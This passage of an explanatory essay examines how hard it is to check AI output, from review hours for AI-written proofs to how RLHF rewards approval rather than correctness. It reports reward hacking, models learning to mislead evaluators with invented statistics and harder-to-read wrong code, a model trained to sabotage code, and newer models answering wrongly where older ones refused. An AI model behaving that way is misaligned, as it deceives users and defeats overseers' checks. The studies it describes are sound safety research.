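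The most ambitious results need the most checking. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed either when the article appeared, and experts usually need months or years to review results of this importance.

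Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Readers like these may give up before reaching a false step, so a lack of reported errors in the least readable manuscripts is weak evidence that they are correct.

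### Reviewer hours for each accepted proof

None of these projects reports how long reviewers spent on each proof, but the Harvard meeting allows a rough estimate. If all 30 reviewers worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent 480 hours on 39 answers, or about 12 hours per answer and 28 hours per answer that passed. The true figure could be lower because of breaks, or higher because the estimate leaves out the editors' time.

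ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 5.8 hours to answer nine of the problems. Reviewing those nine answers, at 12 hours each, took about 110 hours, nearly 20 times as long.

Only the number of answers is known for Aletheia. Mathematicians had to assess about 16 candidate answers for each one that correctly solved the intended problem, and about 42 for each seemingly new solution.

Checking a proof is still often much easier than discovering one. In Abouzaid and colleagues' test, the mathematicians who posed the lattice problem worked on it for four to five months, and those who posed the random-process problem needed four to five weeks. Reviewers spent an average of 12 hours on each AI answer, which is very little by comparison. But the mathematicians who posed a topology problem solved it in about four hours. At the average rate, reviewers would have spent 48 hours checking the four AI answers to it, all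 of which were correct.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that the need for expert checking would limit the usefulness of even a very reliable system. Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers a day and 99 are completely correct. A mathematician can't safely build on any of them without checking it, and checking a difficult paper may take almost as much work as writing one. At 12 hours per paper, checking one day's papers would take 150 reviewers a full eight-hour day.

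Such a tool can be usable even if its error rate is above zero, though the essay concludes otherwise. Papers by human mathematicians contain errors too, and other mathematicians build on them. But small error rates compound. If an argument depends on 50 independent results that are each 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 61%.

Both views can be right, because the time needed to check one proof differs from the total time reviewers have to find. A person who spends months on a proof can't submit many wrong ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117 in total, and half of them did not pass. Reviewing one main result from each of OpenAI's 372 families would take about 4,500 hours, at 12 hours each. The manuscripts may be longer than the First Proof answers, which were limited to 12 pages, and only specialists in the right field can review them.

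Lean proofs can move much of this work from the reviewers to whoever publishes the result. If reviewers had to read in full only the 58% of main results without a Lean proof, the total would fall to about 2,600 hours, plus the time to check the formal statements of the rest. OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof for each of the ten results in a smaller August release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

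## Training models on what reviewers approve

When a rater misses an error during a model's training, the model receives a reward for making it and may repeat it for every later user, whereas an error that a reviewer misses in a brief or a proof initially affects only that document.

### How approval becomes a reward

RLHF turns people's ratings into training in four steps:

1. The model writes one or more answers to a request.
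2. A person rates them. The rating can be a yes or no, a ranking of several answers or a written comment, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).
3. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict such ratings.
4. They adjust the original model, over many more answers, so that it produces what the reward model scores highly.

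Developers need the reward model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer in the last step. But the reward model predicts approval rather than correctness, so the original model can sometimes raise its score without getting more answers right, for instance by adding references that raters like. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Why the errors that raters miss would remain

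Ratings discourage only the errors that raters notice. Suppose a model makes 50 gross errors and 50 plausible ones in a batch of work, and each round of training removes 90% of the gross errors and 20% of the plausible ones. After one round, 5 gross errors and 40 plausible ones remain.

| Rounds of training | Gross errors | Plausible errors | Total | Plausible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
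| 1 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 | 98% |

After two rounds, the total number of errors has fallen by about two thirds, and almost all the remaining ones are plausible. If a reviewer also catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of plausible ones, the reviewer would have found 55 of the original 100 errors but only about 7 of the remaining 32.5. The detection rate drops from 55% to 21%, although the reviewer is as careful as before.

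Training is still worthwhile in this example. It reduces both kinds of error, so the remaining harm falls no matter how severe a plausible error is. Training is more worrying if it disguises errors instead of removing them. Suppose half of the gross errors that disappear in each round come back as plausible ones, because the model still can't solve the problem but now writes a convincing wrong answer. After two rounds there would be about 52 plausible errors, slightly more than at the start, even though the total number of errors would have nearly halved.

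Real removal rates wouldn't stay constant. Training would probably remove the easier plausible errors first, so the 20% rate would fall. But a visible error and a hidden one can have the same cause. A model that starts opening its sources because raters penalise invented ones may also misquote real ones less often. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on approval makes wrong answers rarer or just more convincing.

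### An experiment on approval and correctness

The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared two small models before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). Several people with no time limit had established the right answers. The researchers trained Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, using two different rewards. One reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task. The other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

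In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python solutions to competition problems. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, which had 34 on average. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot, they had found that people evaluating a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

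Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had written them. For reading, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, they hired 10 students with experience in Python, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

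| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the difference can't be due to one version attempting harder questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

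Evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained, although they put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). The increase was widespread, with nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the readers making more mistakes.

The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its chosen answer, using invented statistics or carefully selected quotations as support. One evaluator who saw made-up figures wrote that they showed the answer was correct.

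Programs changed in a similar way. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up the two previous customers even when there were none, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't make that error and passed all five tests the evaluators wrote. In general, the trained model made fewer of the errors that people usually check for. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests.

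The model was wrong about as often as before, but its errors no longer had the features that made them easy to spot. The more worrying form of the selection argument predicts this.

### What the model and its reward could not see

The obvious objections are that the models were small, the programming reward consisted of two easy tests, and the evaluators had little time. An ordinary reader would need perhaps 15 minutes just to read a 5,000-token passage. A developer with better models and more patient raters might get a different result.

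In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading task and found a more serious problem. The reward model never received the passage. Its only inputs were the question, the two answers and the argument it was scoring, so it could reward only what sounded right. The model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

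A model that can't find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues therefore repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer Llama model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they gave the newer model the shortened passages, it learned almost nothing useful, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original decline may have depended on the older model.

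The critique didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong after training had become more convincing. If false approval had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, evaluators would have approved about 24 wrong answers out of every 100 answers before training and about 20 after it. Slightly fewer wrong answers would have got through because the total number of wrong answers fell from 51 to 28. The rise in false approval matters most when training fails to make the model more accurate. With accuracy stuck at 50%, the same rise would increase the number of approved wrong answers from about 23 to 35 per 100.

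The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team argues that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates a rater who has no time to read a long source. The second point has some force, since most of the citation errors in Wiki Education's audit would also be invisible to a rater who didn't open the book. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and didn't mention the missing passages.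 Its results show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but provide little evidence of how often commercial training uses such a reward.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On one set of questions about products in a marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, ranging from about 4% for paltering to 9.8% for weasel words. These figures don't show how many readers came to believe something false.

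### Answers in place of refusals

A refusal is the easiest failure to notice, because the user knows at once that there is no answer. Lexin Zhou and other researchers in Valencia and Cambridge found that newer models refused less and gave more wrong answers instead (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024). The study covered three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM) and thousands of questions about arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. The newest model in the main comparison was GPT-4, from March 2023.

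Accuracy improved as models grew, but mostly on hard questions. According to the researchers' press release on AlphaGalileo, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, users couldn't trust the models completely at any level of difficulty. The models also didn't refuse to answer more often as questions got harder, the way a person might.

The researchers asked volunteers to judge the answers and let them say they weren't sure. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that the volunteers typically accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers as right. SiliconANGLE's *Even as larger AI models improve, answering more questions leads to more wrong answers* (2024) attributes the 10% to easy questions and the 40% to hard ones, a breakdown Engadget doesn't confirm. According to the press release, people could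 tell which questions were hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them.

Volunteers typically avoided approving 60% to 90% of the wrong answers, so José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, overstated the result when he concluded that "Humans are not able to supervise these models". The comparison also doesn't isolate RLHF, because the newer models differed from the older ones in size and training data too. But it shows how a failure can become harder to see while a model improves. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 30 and gets 10 wrong, and its successor answers 75 correctly and gets 25 wrong. If users accept 30% of wrong answers, they believe 3 false answers from the first model and 7 or 8 from its successor.

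### Bugs that people caught and bugs that people planted

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well the contractors who supplied ratings for ChatGPT found errors in code it had written, and whether an AI critic could help them. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained to comment on faults in an answer.

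Most of the test bugs came from a process the paper calls tampering. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code from ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per review. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

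McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. They add that some people could surely outperform the models, but that these contractors were typical of the ones OpenAI used. The contractors were neither novices nor in a hurry, which weakens the objection that Wen's evaluators missed errors only because they had ten minutes.

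The paper also compared the planted bugs with bugs that contractors had already caught during ordinary ChatGPT training. The caught bugs were easier to find and, on average, less severe. This comparison bears directly on whether reviewers catch the errors that matter least, whereas most of the studies in other fields measured only detection or only severity.

Planted bugs aren't a natural sample of the errors raters miss. The contractors decided what to insert, and someone paid to plant a bug will probably choose one that matters. The process also favoured bugs that an AI critic could overlook. So the severity of the planted bugs may reflect the contractors' instructions more than ChatGPT's mistakes. A natural comparison would need bugs that ChatGPT made and nobody caught.

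Planted errors can also be too easy to find or fix. In the Auckland programming course, students repaired planted bugs more often than the model's own. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference when testing a detector that examines a model's internal activity. The detector was almost perfect at recognising bad programs from a model that other researchers had trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on their own model, whose misleading programs had emerged from RLHF.

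McAleese and colleagues came closer to a natural sample by using answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. They ran CriticGPT on many of them, and whenever it reported a problem, a second contractor looked at the answer and the criticism together. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

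A developer who relied on a second human opinion would therefore have concluded that about one "flawless" answer in 17 was bad, and would have missed many others. However, the two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT had objected to. CriticGPT also sometimes invented problems, and its confident criticism may have persuaded some contractors to mark down good answers.

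### AI critics as aids to reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested whether a rater working with an AI critic catches more than either would alone. They gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft, which the contractors could keep, edit, delete or extend. On naturally occurring bugs, these teams wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and other contractors preferred the teams' reviews about 60% of the time. The teams weren't more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors mostly contributed by deleting bad comments and rarely added new ones.

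CriticGPT found the flaw in the folder check described earlier, including the problem with symbolic links, but it exaggerated several minor points in the same review. A critic that makes more comments will catch more real bugs and invent more false ones, and the researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. They also never trained a model on the improved ratings, so the benefit for RLHF is an assumption.

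Criticism from an early version of CriticGPT didn't significantly help contractors with the most difficult errors. The researchers gave them pairs of programs for competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that didn't, and 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had one attempt to find the fault. These wrong programs are probably a better model of highly plausible errors than the planted bugs are, because nobody designed them to contain one describable mistake.

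*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study of expert developers reviewing code. Those given AI-written reviews found more low-severity issues than those without, but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews had drawn their attention to different parts of the code. If this holds generally, an AI critic could raise a rater's detection rate without preventing most of the harm.

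Unlike CriticGPT, current AI reviewers can run the code and write tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort.

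| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Of 1,000 patches that pass, an average AI reviewer would reject about 69 of the 167 wrong ones, but also about 71 of the 833 correct ones. The share of accepted patches that are wrong would fall from 17% to 11%.

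The true performance may be better than measured, because accepting 32 of the 55 wrong patches could have been reasonable. For those 32, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. Without them, the study no longer supports the conclusion that more effort helps. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code in this way.

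AI and human reviewers notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with human reviewers' comments on 179 proposed code changes. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested, and raised many issues that they hadn't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of research papers were impressed that the AI had found mistakes in the authors' code, which they thought a human reviewer wouldn't have looked for. One of the scientists said they hadn't read all of the code, so they couldn't be certain that the AI was right.

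Human reviewers still have to notice when an AI critic is wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI judge of teaching videos by planting errors in its ratings and asking experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Noticing a bad rating didn't always lead them to act. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

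Giving people more information doesn't reliably help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another experiment, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also had the model's advice on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

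Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment on people working with a model, whose results had been more optimistic. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had the same advantage, but raters will have it less often as models learn more.

### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

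When a program can check an answer, developers can use the result as the reward instead of human approval. Training can then remove errors that no rater would have noticed. For example, a proof checker rejects a false step even if it looks natural.

Wen and colleagues found direct evidence for this in an additional experiment, where they rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, while human approval rose slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than under the original rewards. The reading model got no reward for arguing persuasively for a wrong answer, and its arguments stayed unconvincing, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

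The same selection argument applies to automatic tests, however. Training on the two simplest tests produced programs that misled people more than training on the full set of about 34 did. Larger sets also have gaps. Shen and colleagues cite a finding that stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that 30 leading AI agents had used to pass SWE-bench Verified. A model trained on the weaker tests would be rewarded for those patches too.

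In the example with 50 gross and 50 plausible errors, suppose tests can detect half of the plausible ones, and each round of training removes 90% of these, as it does with gross errors. After two rounds, about 17 errors remain instead of 32.5. Reviewers then have about half as many errors to find, but 16 of them are plausible errors that the tests can't detect.

Many of the errors in earlier sections belong to that group. No program can confirm that a reply to a worried parent takes the dangerous diagnosis into account, that a visit note includes the patient's parting remark, or that a brief still includes its best argument. A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant. Partial checks can also change which errors survive. Rewarding a model for citing sources that exist would teach it to stop inventing them, but it would get the same reward for citing a real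 source that doesn't support the claim.

When no program can check an answer, developers can give the reward model more reference information to compare it with. *ContextRL* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. The researchers collected 30,000 wrong answers that a reward model had confidently approved, and found that reward models marked more of them as wrong when given more reference information. The researchers also trained models on sets in which up to 30% of the examples were wrongly approved answers. As that share grew, the models did worse on most benchmarks, particularly in reasoning.

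The missing passage in Wen and colleagues' reading task was reference information of this kind, and it was available without extra work. For a new medical question or an open research problem, someone has to produce the reference first. If an expert must work out the correct answer before the reward model can score the model's attempt, training on that question takes about as much expert time as answering it.
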